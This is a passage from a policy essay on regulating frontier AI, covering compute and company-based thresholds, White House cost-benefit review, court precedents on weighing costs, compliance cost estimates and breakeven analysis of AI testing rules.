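A law could cover any model that can do specified dangerous things, including a small distilled one, and exempt large models that can't. The federal government's voluntary scheme already does something like this for cyberattacks. Statutes can specify benchmark scores, which developers can check but which may be outdated within months. They can also describe a capability in general terms, but then someone has to judge whether a model has it.

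The developer has to test a model to find out whether the law applies, which is circular if testing is one of the duties the law imposes. It also has a reason to test badly, since a poor test might not show that the law applies. *Beyond Training* reports a related criticism of the EU Act by a scholar named Carey, who argues that "systemic risk" is such an uncertain trigger that private companies end up defining the risk themselves.

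Lawmakers could reduce the problem by combining compute thresholds with capability tests. Developers whose training compute exceeded a threshold would have to run a standard set of tests, and the expensive duties would apply only to those whose results called for them. The threshold could then be quite low, because crossing it would cost a developer only the price of the tests. The EU comes close to this with its thresholds at 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP and its power to move smaller models into the upper tier. However, it requires full evaluation only in that tier, where models have already been classified as posing systemic risk.

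#### Regulating the company

A June 2025 Carnegie Endowment essay on entity-based regulation starts from an old dispute about whether to regulate AI models or their uses. It finds serious faults in both approaches and argues that rules on uses, which supposedly favor innovation, can be far more onerous than rules on models. Rules on uses can reach every hospital, bank and school that adopts the technology, while a developer deals with one set of model rules.

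Entity-based regulation covers companies. If a law applied to any company that spent more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research, it would cover that company's public, internal and small distilled models, as well as the extra computation it runs after training. This approach suits internal models especially well, because their danger comes partly from how the company behaves. The bookkeeping firm would be exempt without anyone having to count its computing operations.

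Such a law would miss a frugal company with a dangerous product, and it could do little about a model that anyone can download and modify. A large company might also move risky work to a small partner, unless the law counted affiliates, as SB 53 does. Michigan's pending bill, H.B. 4668, is meant to close part of the gap by covering a model that took more than $5 million in computation if its developer had also spent over $100 million on computing for its models in the previous 12 months. CSIS thinks the drafters had R1 in mind. The bill would cover a cheap model from a company with a big research program but not an equally capable one from a university.

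SB 53 already regulates partly by company, because one of its thresholds is the developer's revenue. But its full duties apply only when both the revenue and computation thresholds are met, so it can miss a dangerous model when either one isn't. A law that applied the duties when either threshold was met would miss fewer dangerous models, but it would also cover every large retailer and oil company. A company trigger based on AI research spending therefore makes more sense than one based on revenue.

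Others would put more of the effort into the industries that use AI. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in those industries matters as much as managing frontier models, and that developers cannot do it alone. She is right that a developer can't repair a water plant's outdated control system, but the plant's engineers can't find out what an unreleased model can do, so her argument supports regulating both.

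#### Thresholds that can change

A legislature can also keep its threshold and let an agency update it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that an agency can change a definition faster than a legislature can and usually knows the subject better, but that a definition in a statute has more democratic authority and is harder to challenge in court. After *Loper Bright*, an American agency would want the statute to give it explicit power to adjust the threshold.

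The European Commission can amend the AI Act's 10^25 threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, though the Act has no formula for when or by how much. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. By Epoch's count, that would remove about 15 of the 18 models now in the top tier, which would be hard to justify without evidence that those models are safe.

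California's legislators considered but decided against giving this power to the state attorney general. Instead, the Department of Technology will report to the legislature each year, starting in 2027, on whether the definitions need to change. If a January report leads to a statute that takes effect the following January, the computation used to train frontier models will have grown about fourfold between the two dates at its recent pace. The legislature may prefer that delay to letting an official extend the law to new companies. It could have shortened the delay and kept some control by letting the department change the threshold quickly within set limits, for example by lowering it to no less than 10^25 operations.

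*Regulating the Frontier* (Bailey, 2026), an American Enterprise Institute report on the three state laws, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November whose lead writer was Scott Singer, similarly presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. It treats the choice of which companies to cover as one that California still has to make well. Several of its contributors have since moved to AI companies or to the state office that receives the incident reports, so they know the subject well but also have a stake in it.

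The case for transparency is persuasive for the covered companies. But the evidence SB 53 produces will come almost entirely from developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, so the Department of Technology will know very little about models below that threshold when it considers whether to lower it. Before advising the legislature, the department could ask the federal testing center to examine a few models just below the threshold each year, or pay for such tests itself.

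## Cost-benefit requirements and how courts enforce them

California's legislators could set thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue without showing that the benefits justified the costs. A federal agency that wanted the same thresholds in a rule would have to make that case to the White House, and perhaps also to a judge. Presidential orders impose the White House requirement on nearly every agency. The showing a court requires depends mostly on the statute that authorizes the rule.

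Suppose the Commerce Department proposes that anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must test it for dangerous biological and cyber abilities before release. The rule would cover eight developers and cost each of them $20 million a year, or $160 million in total.

### White House review

In 1981 President Reagan told agencies to regulate only if the benefits of a rule outweighed its costs. President Clinton replaced his order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, under which the benefits should "justify" the costs. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* treats the new wording as keeping the essence of the old. Later presidents of both parties have kept Clinton's order. But "justify" leaves more room for benefits that nobody can price. An official can sensibly judge that reducing the risk of an engineered epidemic justifies a cost of $160 million without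 claiming to know what the reduction is worth in dollars.

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which has about 60 staff, applies the order. In *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, Clark (2025), then OIRA's acting head, told agencies that a rule is significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year, or if it raises novel legal or policy issues. Almost any rule on frontier AI would raise such issues. The testing rule also meets the $100 million threshold, so the department would have to supply a full analysis comparing its plan with the alternatives.

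OIRA's instructions for that analysis are in Circular A-4, which dates from 2003. The Biden administration rewrote it in 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version discounted future effects at 2 percent a year, let agencies give extra weight to gains for poorer people, and recommended counting effects worldwide. It had governed most final rules for a month when President Trump ordered its withdrawal in January 2025. The 2003 version is back in force.

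The discount rate matters a lot for distant harms. At 2 percent, $1 billion of damage avoided 30 years from now counts as $552 million today. At the 2003 version's two rates, 3 and 7 percent, it counts as $412 million or $131 million. But even at 7 percent, the harm from an attack within the next three years is discounted by less than a fifth. For frontier AI, the rule on whose losses count probably matters more than the discount rate. Under the 2003 version, agencies are supposed to focus on people in the United States and report foreign effects separately, so an epidemic that killed mostly foreigners would have little effect on the main estimate.

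Trump's order, Executive Order 14192, also requires an agency to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever it proposes a new one, and to offset the new rule's costs. The offset counts only costs, so even if the testing rule brought benefits of $400 million a year, the department would have to find $160 million of savings elsewhere. The order exempts rules on national security and homeland security (Federal Register, 2025). A rule against AI-assisted weapons might qualify, especially if the Department of Homeland Security wrote it, as the AI Kill Switch Act would provide. The exemption in Executive Order 12866 is narrower, covering mainly military and foreign affairs, so the same rule could be exempt from the ten-for-one requirement and still need a cost-benefit analysis.

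Agencies do not seem to be reaching the ten-to-one ratio with their biggest rules. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026) counted 25 deregulatory and 12 regulatory actions among recently completed rules with large economic effects. The institute, which campaigns for less regulation, conceded that the administration had yet to demonstrate the full ratio. Agencies can also count smaller repeals and withdrawn guidance toward the total.

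Another 2025 order, Executive Order 14215, extended White House review to independent agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Congress had given such agencies some protection from the president by limiting his power to fire their leaders. The Supreme Court held those limits unconstitutional for the FTC in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Congress would now find it hard to create an AI commission that could ignore OIRA.

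The review system was still running in November 2026, when the EPA sent OIRA a final rule on chemical risk. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, reported a proposal by two tax scholars, Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant, to exempt a large class of rules for which they find the analysis of little use. A company cannot sue an agency for failing to follow these orders, though, and must base its suit on a statute.

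### Six decisions about cost

Textile workers who breathe cotton dust can develop a disabling lung disease. OSHA, the agency in the Benzene case, set strict dust limits under a statute that required it to protect workers "to the extent feasible." Manufacturers argued that OSHA first had to show that the health gains justified the cost, which it estimated at roughly $650 million. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the Cotton Dust case, the Supreme Court rejected that argument. It read "feasible" as capable of being done, and held that OSHA could not weigh health against cost differently from Congress, which had placed workers' health above any cost the industry could survive.

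The EPA fared much worse ten years later with a ban on nearly all asbestos products. The Toxic Substances Control Act let it restrict chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk," but required it to choose the "least burdensome" adequate measure. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban. The EPA had compared a total ban with doing nothing and had not properly examined the options in between, such as labels or exposure limits. It also had not shown that substitutes were safer, for example in car brakes. The judges calculated that banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives, which they compared unfavorably with the number of people who die from swallowing toothpicks.

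The EPA had spent ten years on the ban. After losing, it hardly used that power again until 2016, when Congress rewrote the Act and took costs out of the finding of unreasonable risk. The EPA now considers costs only when it chooses a remedy. In May 2026 it found, without considering costs, that an industrial solvent posed an unreasonable risk in 15 uses (Arnold & Porter, 2026). Four months later the Fifth Circuit ruled that the EPA must judge each use of a chemical separately, according to The Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026). A similar reading of an AI statute could cause serious trouble, because a frontier model has many uses and the risk from each might look too small to regulate.

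A statute can also forbid an agency from considering cost. In 1997 the EPA tightened its limits on ozone and fine particles under a section of the Clean Air Act that requires standards "requisite to protect the public health." Industry groups argued that the EPA had to weigh the cost. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Other sections of the Act mention cost expressly, and the justices would not assume that Congress had granted so important a power in vague words. States could still consider cost when they decided how to meet the limits.

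*Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009) concerned power plants that kill billions of fish a year by drawing in cooling water. The Clean Water Act requires the "best technology available for minimizing adverse environmental impact." The most protective technology would have cut the deaths by up to 98 percent, but it would have cost about $3.5 billion a year, nine times as much as the EPA's choice. The Supreme Court let the EPA weigh costs against benefits because "best" could mean most efficient and the statute did not mention cost. Justice Stevens objected in dissent that the EPA had put a money value on only about 2 percent of the fish, the ones people catch.

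Some statutes list economic effects that an agency must consider. The SEC, for example, must consider whether its rules promote "efficiency, competition, and capital formation." In 2010 it adopted a rule letting shareholders who had held 3 percent of a company for three years put their own board candidates on the company's ballot. The D.C. Circuit struck down the rule in *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011). The court found that the SEC had neither estimated what companies would spend opposing such candidates nor explained why it couldn't, and that it had counted costs and benefits inconsistently. It also faulted the SEC for not properly considering whether unions and public pension funds would use the threat of a contest to win concessions.

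*Michigan v. EPA* (2015) concerned toxic emissions from power plants, which Congress had told the EPA to regulate if it found this "appropriate and necessary." The EPA decided to regulate without considering cost. It later estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year, while the reductions in toxic pollutants would bring only $4 million to $6 million in benefits that it could put a dollar value on. The same equipment would also remove fine particles, which raised total benefits to at least $37 billion. The Supreme Court held, by a one-vote majority, that "appropriate" required the EPA to consider cost when deciding whether to regulate. The dissenters replied that the EPA had considered cost later, when it set the emission limits.

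The majority let the EPA choose its method and did not require a formal analysis that put a dollar figure on every effect. An agency can therefore be required to consider cost without having to quantify it. *Business Roundtable* comes closer to requiring numbers, but the SEC might still have won that case if it had explained well why it lacked them.

### What the wording of an AI law would require

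A drafter can largely choose among these outcomes. The table lists phrases that might appear in an AI statute and the likely result of each if a court followed the closest precedent.

| Wording | Closest case | What the agency would do about cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards "to the extent feasible" | *American Textile* | Ask whether the industry can bear it, without balancing |
| Standards "requisite to protect public safety" | *American Trucking* | Ignore it when setting the standard |
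| The "best available" safeguards | *Entergy* | Weigh it if the agency chooses to |
| "Appropriate" testing | *Michigan* | Consider it in some form |
| The "least burdensome" protection from unreasonable risk | *Corrosion Proof Fittings* | Analyze each serious alternative and show why cheaper ones fail |
| Must consider effects on innovation and competition | *Business Roundtable* | Estimate those effects or explain why it can't |

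The third row has been less secure since *Loper Bright*. In *Entergy* the Court deferred to the EPA's reasonable reading of the statute, but judges must now find the best reading themselves. In *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, Graham and Noe (2026) expect the change to help cost-benefit analysis. They point out that *Loper Bright* cites *Michigan* twice, and conclude that an agency must weigh costs and benefits unless its statute forbids this. They ran OIRA's reviews under President George W. Bush and helped design the EPA's approach in *Entergy*.

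Clark's guidance to agencies similarly describes *Michigan* as a general default rule. That is too broad a reading of a case about the word "appropriate," and *American Trucking* remains good law. But some judges are moving in that direction. In 2023, the Fifth Circuit struck down a requirement that charter fishing boats carry tracking devices because the benefits were too small to justify the cost. In 2026, a federal judge in Texas rejected an FTC rule that made merging companies file more information. The rule had tripled the cost of filing, and the FTC had not adequately shown that the benefits were reasonably related to that cost. A rule that made AI developers send reports to an agency could be challenged on the same grounds.

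The D.C. Circuit has been more deferential to agencies. In August 2026 it upheld the EPA's decision to list two long-lasting industrial chemicals as hazardous, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS*. The court rejected industry groups' objections to the EPA's cost-benefit analysis and to its decision to go ahead while the costs were uncertain. A developer with a Texas office would therefore have a good reason to sue in Texas, unless Congress required all challenges to be heard in Washington.

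### A testing rule from first draft to judgment

The Commerce Department's economists would start by estimating the probability that a model enables an attack. The earlier figures assumed that each model has a one in 10,000 chance per year of enabling a trillion-dollar attack. On those figures, tests that halved the risk from all eight models would bring benefits of $400 million a year. If the chance were one in a million, the benefits would be $4 million a year, far below the cost. A draft that reported only the $400 million estimate would be easy to challenge, because any opponent could cite the lower one.

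The department would also have to avoid the EPA's mistake with asbestos. Suppose a quick screening test costs $1 million a model and shows that four of the eight need the full tests, which brings the total down to $88 million. If screening catches nearly everything that universal testing would, the department needs a reason to reject screening, such as evidence that developers can train a model to do badly on the screening test.

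OIRA then has up to 90 days to review the draft, and companies can ask to meet its staff. Other agencies also comment, and the Defense Department might object that delay would help China, or ask for stricter tests. OIRA can send the draft back, but pressure from within the White House is likely to matter more than flaws in the cost-benefit analysis. The department issuing the rule would need its ten repeals at this point unless the national-security exemption applied.

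After a rule is published, a court can stop it because the agency didn't adequately answer a single important comment. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air-pollution plan for 23 states because the EPA had probably not explained why the plan would still make sense if some of them dropped out. Someone commenting on the testing rule could similarly ask what would happen to its benefits if users switched to foreign models that nobody tests. A department that had assumed worldwide compliance would have to redo its estimate.

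Congress can cancel a finished rule by passing a resolution that the president signs. The agency then needs a new statute to issue a substantially similar rule. Graham and Noe report that Trump had signed 22 of these resolutions in his second term by February 2026, and they note that cost-benefit analysis has no formal role in the process. Congress and a new president could therefore cancel a testing rule issued late in the previous presidency, even if its cost-benefit analysis was good.

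If developers sued, a department that had ignored cost when its statute said "appropriate" would lose under *Michigan*. A department would have a fair chance in a Washington court if it reported benefits of $4 million to $400 million, admitted that it could not narrow the range, and explained why it thought the higher figures deserved weight. A Texas judge might hold that the department had not shown benefits reasonably related to a cost of $160 million. The department would then have to rework the rule, perhaps for years, while developers released several generations of models without the tests.

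### How often weak analysis stops a rule

In 2024, one researcher reviewed the literature, interviewed a few administrative lawyers, and concluded that cost-benefit requirements would probably not stop a frontier AI rule. Agencies withdraw only about 6 percent of rules during OIRA's review, and OIRA formally returns fewer than 1 percent. About 30 percent of rules challenged in court fail, but usually on procedural or other legal grounds. Judges had mostly asked whether an agency gave some sensible reason for its choices, which a competent agency should be able to do.

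Agencies rarely produce the full cost-benefit calculation. The researcher cited a study by Caroline Cecot and Robert Hahn of 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018. Agencies quantified at least some costs and some benefits for only 37 of them. Many agencies write the analysis after settling on the rule. The researcher guessed that fewer than 15 percent of rules reach OIRA with an analysis good enough to influence their content.

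The researcher expressed little confidence in any of this. Most of the judgments were based on two to four people or texts, and some on one person. The two failure rates are also for rules in general, most of which cover subjects that agencies have regulated for decades.

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* just before the study appeared. *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026) cites early results that suggest the government now wins about half of its disputes over what a statute means, down from about 70 percent. The researcher had wondered whether a second Trump administration would bring back cost caps. It has, with a much steeper ratio than the first administration's two-for-one rule. OIRA has also promised to finish reviewing a repeal within 28 days, or 14 if the agency considers the old rule plainly unlawful. A testing rule would therefore be easier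 to repeal than to adopt.

The optimistic conclusion probably still holds at OIRA for a rule the president wants, since OIRA's roughly 60 civil servants are unlikely to block it over its economics. It now looks doubtful in court, at least in Texas. But the same judges can strike down careless deregulation. The first Trump administration had lost nearly 90 percent of its regulatory cases by mid-2019, by one count reported by the legal scholars Richard Revesz and Michael Livermore.

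### The objection to pricing lives

The economist Frank Ackerman and the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling think cost-benefit analysis itself is flawed. In *Priceless* (2004), they object to the value of a statistical life, the amount agencies assign to a risk reduction that would prevent one death on average. Economists often derive it from wages. If workers accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job with an added one-in-10,000 chance of death, the implied value is $10 million. Ackerman and Heinzerling argue that many workers don't know the risks or have no better job available, and that a worker's bargain with an employer is a poor guide to what a community should tolerate from a polluter.

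They also argue that the method favors whatever has a price. Companies can usually estimate what new equipment will cost, but the benefits of protecting an ecosystem or a child's abilities drop out of the total because nobody can reliably price them. In a later paper with Rachel Massey, they concluded that a cost-benefit test would probably have rejected the removal of lead from gasoline, strict limits on the workplace carcinogen vinyl chloride, and the decision not to dam the Grand Canyon, given what officials knew at the time. Lead is an awkward example, because the EPA's own cost-benefit analysis in 1985 supported a much faster phase-out.

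A recent change at the EPA supports their worry about missing benefits. In January 2026 the agency stopped putting a dollar value on the lives that its fine-particle and ozone rules would save, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). Newsday reported that under President Biden the agency had estimated up to $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent on reducing fine particles. The agency now considers such figures too uncertain to publish. A spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that the EPA would still consider health effects without assigning them a dollar value.

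That is possible in principle, but an official who sees $160 million in one column and a paragraph of description in the other will be tempted to treat the description as worth nothing. Researchers have studied air pollution for decades and have deaths to count. If its effects are too uncertain to price, the effects of an AI testing rule certainly are too. The episode is also awkward for Ackerman and Heinzerling's argument. The EPA has stopped putting a dollar value on some lives, as they would want, but it still puts one on the costs, and the likely result is weaker regulation.

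Amy Sinden, who also criticizes Sunstein's default principles, proposes a way to consider costs without pricing every effect. In *Formality and Informality in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2015), she describes a range of methods. In the most formal, an agency puts a dollar value on every effect of many alternatives and picks the one with the largest net benefit. In the most informal, it describes the advantages and drawbacks and checks whether the costs are far out of proportion to the benefits. She favors informal methods in most cases because formal ones produce results that look more precise than the data can support.

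In an informal analysis of the testing rule, the agency would state the $160 million cost, explain what the tests can and cannot detect, and consider whether the cost is excessive for some protection against a catastrophe. This satisfies *Michigan*, but it also gives officials more freedom to justify whatever they already wanted and gives a skeptical judge less to check.

### The replies

Sunstein, who ran OIRA under President Obama, answers that the value of a statistical life measures what people will pay to avoid small risks, not the price of a person. If they would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk and a rule makes them pay $5,000, the rule forces them to buy protection they think is too expensive. He accepts that the case is simple only when the people protected are also the ones who pay. With frontier AI they mostly aren't, since developers would pay for the tests and strangers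 would suffer the attack. His argument for respecting people's own choices is therefore weaker here, although the figure may still help an agency treat different dangers consistently.

Sunstein's stronger reply is that a full analysis makes officials consider both the costs and the benefits of a new rule. People judge a danger by how easily they can picture it, so officials may neglect the costs after a widely reported disaster and the benefits in quiet times. Considering both favors regulation when a danger has not yet produced a memorable disaster, which is roughly true of AI-assisted biological attacks.

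In 2001, when Graham headed OIRA, the office used the method in that way in letters to two agencies. It pressed for labels showing the trans fats in food and urged OSHA to consider promoting defibrillators in workplaces. The Food and Drug Administration has required the labels since 2006. OIRA could send Commerce a similar letter about testing frontier models, though such letters are much rarer than objections to rules that agencies propose.

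Revesz and Livermore, in *Retaking Rationality* (2008), agree that agencies have often used cost-benefit analysis against regulation, but they blame faults that agencies can correct. Analysts have counted a rule's accidental harms while ignoring its accidental benefits, and have assumed that industry will never find a cheaper way to comply. They would presumably want the department to count the incidental discovery of ordinary security flaws as a benefit of the testing rule, and to expect costs to fall as developers automate the tests. They advise supporters of regulation to take part in the argument over methods, because agencies will use cost-benefit analysis anyway.

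Revesz later ran OIRA under Biden. Graham and Noe, who served a Republican president, disagree with him about much of the history of cost-benefit analysis but agree that it is not inherently biased for or against regulation. The EPA's change of practice shows how much the results depend on who is using it. Because there is so little data on catastrophic AI risk, officials of either party could easily produce the answer they wanted.

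### Lessons from financial crises

Financial regulators have faced a similar problem for longer. A banking crisis is rare, spreads through the whole economy, and harms people who never dealt with the banks that caused it. John Coates, a legal scholar, examined six financial rules in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* (2015), including bank capital requirements and a limit on banks' trading for their own profit. He concluded that nobody could produce a reliable quantified analysis of such rules, because finance affects nearly everything else in the economy, people in finance change their behavior in response to rules, and relationships in past data break down as markets change. In his view, the resulting numbers are guesses that hide the regulator's judgment.

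All three of Coates's reasons apply to frontier AI, especially the last. Estimates of how well a safeguard stopped misuse of last year's models may be of little use in predicting how well it will work on this year's. Coates wanted agencies to keep weighing costs and benefits, but he opposed having courts enforce a duty to quantify them.

Regulators have still estimated the benefits of preventing crises. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, estimated in 2010 that a country had a banking crisis every 20 to 25 years on average. The median estimate of the total loss was 63 percent of one year's output, so cutting the yearly chance of a crisis by one percentage point was worth about 0.63 percent of output each year. Other studies put the loss between 19 and 158 percent, which meant a benefit of 0.19 to 1.58 percent. That eightfold range was still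 narrow enough to support higher capital requirements, because their estimated cost was low. For the testing rule, the two probabilities differ by a factor of 100. An AI regulator also has no past catastrophe to count, whereas the committee had dozens of past crises.

Courts have allowed financial regulators to act without quantifying a rule's benefits in some cases. After the 2008 crisis, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission made certain investment funds register and report data on their trading. The funds complained that it had not put a number on the benefit of preventing another crisis. The D.C. Circuit rejected the complaint in *Investment Company Institute v. CFTC* (2013), saying that the law does not require agencies "to measure the immeasurable." In *The Cost-Benefit Revolution* (2018), Sunstein thinks a court should uphold even a rule that costs $600 million and reduces the risk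 of a financial crisis by an unknown amount, because a crisis is so destructive. He would still prefer the agency to calculate how large the reduction must be for the rule to break even.

Regulators were less successful when they singled out one company. Congress had created the Financial Stability Oversight Council to identify nonbank firms whose distress could threaten the financial system and to place them under stricter supervision. The council chose the insurer MetLife in 2014. It assessed how far the damage would spread if MetLife were in distress, but did not estimate how likely that distress was. It also declined to consider what the supervision would cost the company. In *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), a federal judge in Washington cancelled the decision on both grounds, relying on *Michigan* for the second. The government dropped its appeal in 2018.

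An American agency with the European Commission's power to label a particular model a systemic risk would be open to the same challenge. It might show in tests that the model could help someone make a pathogen, yet have no defensible estimate of how likely anyone was to try. The judge in MetLife's case faulted the council partly for abandoning its own earlier guidance, in which it had promised to assess the company's vulnerability. An AI agency should therefore not promise to estimate a probability if it can't do so. Congress could reduce the legal risk further by stating in the statute that a dangerous capability is enough for the label, and whether the agency must consider the developer's costs before applying it.

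## Estimating the costs and benefits of frontier AI rules

A department defending a frontier AI rule in court would first look for existing figures from other officials. Most of the available figures concern ordinary uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants, and nearly all are estimates of costs. Economists have tried to estimate the benefits by treating an AI catastrophe as a small chance of death for everyone.

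### Official cost estimates

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost between €100 million and €500 million in total by 2025. Papers accompanying its *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* give figures for a single high-risk system. A company would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance, with recurring costs of €5,000 to €8,000. Each member state would need between one and 25 full-time staff. The Commission described the benefits, such as greater public trust in AI, only in words. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews these assessments, gave a negative opinion on a draft.

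Other estimates were much higher. A study for the Commission put the yearly cost for an average AI product at about €30,000, or 17 percent of the investment in it, according to DataGuidance. Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, calculated that a smaller firm with a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. He was writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed much of the Act.

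Much of the €400,000 was for a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing and checking a product. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reported that Commission staff left this cost out because they believed most companies making AI already had such a system. The staff were right to count only the work that a rule adds. But a new company with a dozen employees is unlikely to have a quality management system, so an average can hide the higher costs that such firms would pay.

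The two sides also disagreed about how many systems the Act would cover. CEPS (2021), a Brussels research institute, objected that Mueller had treated whole sectors, worth €3.4 trillion, as high-risk, when the Act covers only particular uses within them. In education, for example, it covers software that grades students or decides whom to admit, but not software that schedules classes. CEPS was right, and the error could easily make the total several times too high.

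None of these figures covers frontier models, because lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models after 2021. The cost of the high-risk duties has also changed since then. When the European Commission proposed postponing these duties in 2025, it warned that late technical standards and delays in appointing national authorities could raise compliance costs significantly.

California's estimate also concerns ordinary uses. The state commissioned economists to assess draft privacy rules that would make companies study the risks of certain data processing and let people opt out of some automated decisions. Rinehart (2025) explains their method in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* The economists assumed that a risk assessment takes 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law would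 need one, so they averaged the costs for a quarter, half and all of them, which gave $207 million. Changes to automated decision systems would cost another $835 million in the first year.

Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, objects to the averaging and to the assumption that companies would do the work themselves. An outside consultant at $148 an hour would charge $17,760 for the same assessment. Both objections are reasonable. The figures also leave out the reason for the rule, which is what a person gains by keeping software from deciding on a loan application.

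In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, or run very large computing clusters, to report to it every quarter. The department expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies, all "well-resourced", according to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*. It estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours per company if there were 15. The rule was still listed as a proposal that November in AGORA, a database of AI policies, under *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule in January 2025.

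The department did not convert the 5,000 hours into dollars. At the $100.61 an hour that California's economists used for lawyers, the hours would cost about $500,000 a year. Trade groups called 5,000 hours far too low, and the head of a payments company guessed that each developer would spend between $570,000 and $815,500. Even the top of that range comes to only about $12 million a year for 15 companies.

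Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours for the Commerce rule. The estimates were 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. He takes them as a sign that official figures are too low, but ChatGPT's estimate was below the official figure, and the fourfold spread mainly shows that the estimates were guesses.

In their first year, California's two provisions would cost about 2,000 times as much as Commerce's 5,000 hours at a lawyer's wage, mostly because they cover more companies. A de minimis exemption for small or harmless systems could therefore save a lot under a rule like California's but almost nothing under a reporting rule for 15 rich companies. Reporting is also the cheap part of frontier regulation. The testing rule in the earlier example would cost far more, at $160 million a year for eight developers, because the companies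 would have to run the tests as well as describe them.

### Whether AI will make compliance cheaper

Cost estimates for AI rules may soon be out of date, because AI can do some of the compliance work. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that AI systems will increasingly be able to test other models for weaknesses, watch for security incidents, write transparency reports and correspond with regulators. They place themselves on opposite sides of the general debate about regulating AI, which gives their agreement some weight. The Obama administration's climate rule for power plants is a precedent. It turned out much cheaper to meet than officials first estimated, largely because renewable energy became cheaper.

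O'Keefe and Frazier admit that some costs would remain. Some tests need human experts, and guards must be physically present at a data center. If a law makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model for download, no software can shorten the wait. Suppose that each developer spends $15 million of its $20 million testing budget on computer-based work, and that AI cuts this part by 90 percent. The cost falls to $6.5 million per developer and $52 million for all eight. That would substantially increase the rule's net benefit if its benefits were $400 million a year, but the rule would still fail a cost-benefit test if they were only $4 million, the low estimate.

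Their most original proposal is an automatability trigger, a clause that delays a law until software can do most of the work of complying with it. In their example, Congress restricts the export of models that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The law takes effect only after the Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated test can identify such models for at most $10,000 per model, while wrongly flagging at most 1 percent of harmless models and missing at most 1 percent of dangerous ones.

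This trigger would protect small developers better than a computation threshold does, because it limits the cost of compliance rather than only exempting developers who can't afford it. But if one model in 1,000 is dangerous, a test that meets the standard could flag ten harmless models for every dangerous one, and someone would have to examine all of them. A worse problem is that the law would not be in force when people need it if models that can help make a pathogen arrive before the automated test does. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this, and also that a malicious developer could use the test to train a model to be better at making pathogens. The trigger seems best suited to paperwork requirements, where a late start does little harm.

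### The value of a statistical life

Benefits are harder to estimate than costs. For deadly risks, agencies start from the value of a statistical life, the sum they assign to preventing one death on average. The newsletter Platypus Economics gives the example of airbags, which cost American car buyers about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life. At $10 million a life, the benefit is $50 billion, so requiring airbags easily passes a cost-benefit test.

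To estimate the value of a statistical life, American agencies mostly rely on wage studies, while European agencies more often use surveys. The results vary. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the Department of Transportation used $11.8 million in 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Prices and incomes have risen since then, so $13 million is a reasonable and perhaps slightly low figure for today.

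Agencies developed the value of a statistical life for accidents that kill a few people at a time. It extends fairly naturally to a catastrophe, since a one-in-a-million chance of dying is the same for an individual whether they would die alone or with everyone else. But the surveys and wage studies behind it do not measure what people would pay to prevent the deaths of their children, their friends and the rest of their country all at once. Most people would presumably pay more for that than to reduce only their own risk.

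### Breakeven analysis

An agency that cannot estimate how much a rule would reduce a risk can calculate how much it would *have* to. This is breakeven analysis, and the formula is simple:

required yearly reduction in probability = yearly cost of the rule ÷ loss if the harm happens.

A demanding frontier rule might cost $2 billion a year, perhaps because it requires protection against foreign spies as well as testing. At $13 million per life, the death of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $4,420 trillion. The rule would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of that event by about one in 2.2 million.

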